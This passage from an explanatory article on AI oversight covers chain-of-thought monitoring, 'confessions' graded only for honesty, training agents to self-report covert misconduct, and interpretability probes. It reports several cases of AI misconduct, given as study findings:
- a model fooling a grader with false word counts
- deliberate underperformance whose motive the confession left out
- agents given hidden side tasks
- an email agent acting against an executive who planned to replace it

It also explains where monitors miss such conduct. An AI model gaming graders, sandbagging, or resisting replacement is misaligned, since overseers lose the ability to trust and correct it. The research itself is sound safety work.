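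None of these tests gave the model tools or a memory store. The support model was called an agent, but it received the company's internal data in its prompt. The reward formula may also have a problem with stored notes. If the note "supplier B approved" is in the prompt and the agent pays in every attempt, the payment is equally likely after every CoT, so the reward is zero whether or not the CoT mentions the note. Researchers might avoid this by including the note in only some attempts, but nobody seems to have tried it.

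### Training models to report on themselves

A developer can also ask the model for a separate account of what it did. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* defines a confession as a second output that is graded only for honesty during training. A model that cheated in its answer keeps any reward it earned by cheating and gets another for admitting it. The confession lists the goals a good answer should have met, states whether the model met each one, and ends with any uncertainties or judgement calls.

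A model could also try to fool the confession grader, but Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that telling the truth is usually easier. Suppose an honest attempt at a coding task passes the tests 10% of the time and a trick passes them 50% of the time, so the trick earns more reward on average. Denying the trick in the confession might also work half the time. But the model can point to the trick instead, and if the grader accepts this more than half the time, confessing earns more reward than denying.

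One test used a grader that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool it by writing false word counts, such as "(12)", after its sentences. The same grader also judged the confessions, but their accuracy still rose to nearly 100%. Confessions also work when a model writes no CoT, which makes them a possible fallback if CoTs become less informative.

On OpenAI's monitorability tests, however, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the CoT, partly because many of those tests are about what influenced an answer rather than whether the model did something wrong. In a test of deliberate underperformance, confessions also seemed to get worse after training. The model usually admitted giving wrong answers but left out that it was trying to avoid a high score.

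Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, tried a related method on agents with tools. They gave agents a hidden side task in 45 invented environments and recorded the agents' actions. They then inserted a call to a reporting tool next to every tool call that served the side task, and trained the model on the edited records. They aimed to make the model habitually report its covert misconduct, without trying to change its goals.

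They then tested the agents in 15 other environments, with up to 70 tools and typically 39 to 51 tool calls per run, and measured how often misconduct both succeeded and went unnoticed:

Undetected success = P(misconduct succeeds) × P(nobody detects it, given that it succeeds)

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% |

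The agents almost never reported themselves when they had done nothing wrong. Self-reports were especially good at revealing misconduct that looks normal from outside, such as favoring one airline's expensive flights. A separate monitor did as well or better on conspicuous actions, such as downloading malware. At a 5% false alarm rate, strong monitors missed 38% to 46% of the cases that self-reports caught, so using both makes sense.

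All the training examples came from agents instructed to misbehave, so Lee and colleagues also tested an agent that managed a company's email and discovered that an executive wanted to replace it. The agent sometimes acted against him without being told to, and the trained version often reported this too. The three models are now fairly old, and a newer model might be better at misbehaving without reporting it.

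Self-reports depend on the agent recognising that it has done something wrong. Barak and colleagues found that confessions fail more often when a model is confused than when it misbehaves on purpose. On Thursday, the invoice agent believes the firm has approved supplier B, so it has nothing to confess. A confession on Monday might have been more useful, because the agent could have listed its guess about the bank account under uncertainties. The harness would have to store the confession with the note.

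### Text or internal states

Researchers disagree about which of these approaches deserves more effort. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside models), considers CoT monitoring useful today but argues for much more investment in tools that examine internal states. Developers introduced the CoT to make models better at hard tasks, and he expects them to choose capability over transparency if the two conflict. He also argues that a model can never write down everything it computes, because even reading the prompt involves much computation that produces no text. Monitors should therefore assume that a CoT can be deceptive.

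Some researchers would rather move more of the computation into text. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes training models to stop a forward pass early when the next token is easy to predict, which would leave less room for hidden reasoning. Others would ban recurrent architectures.

The case for relying mainly on text is strongest for current systems. Guan and colleagues found that monitors catch more when they read the CoT than when they see only actions. OpenAI also notes that training favours CoTs that help the model reach a rewarded answer, which is a reason to expect useful content in them. A person or a language model can notice something unexpected in a CoT, whereas a probe detects only what it was trained to detect. The tool-need probe still gets about a quarter of its cases wrong, and OpenAI does not use the probes on some of its most sensitive workloads.

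Potts doubts that existing interpretability methods will be enough, though he acknowledges that, as an interpretability researcher, he would be expected to favour them. Before anyone outside OpenAI had seen the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, he bet that the agents' CoTs would describe it in detail, and many did. He objects to assuming that future models' CoTs will be as informative, and the decline from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra suggests that his worry is reasonable.

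How much this matters depends largely on whether developers can repair a CoT once it has become less informative. Anwar and colleagues' results are encouraging, but they come from models the researchers degraded on purpose, and nobody has shown that the method works on a frontier model whose CoT has become less informative on its own. Meanwhile, a developer with access to both the CoT and probe readings can compare them. If the CoT describes a tool call as routine but a probe rates it as high-risk, a more thorough monitor could read the full record before the call goes through. Probes' false-alarm rates are so far too high to justify blocking the call automatically.
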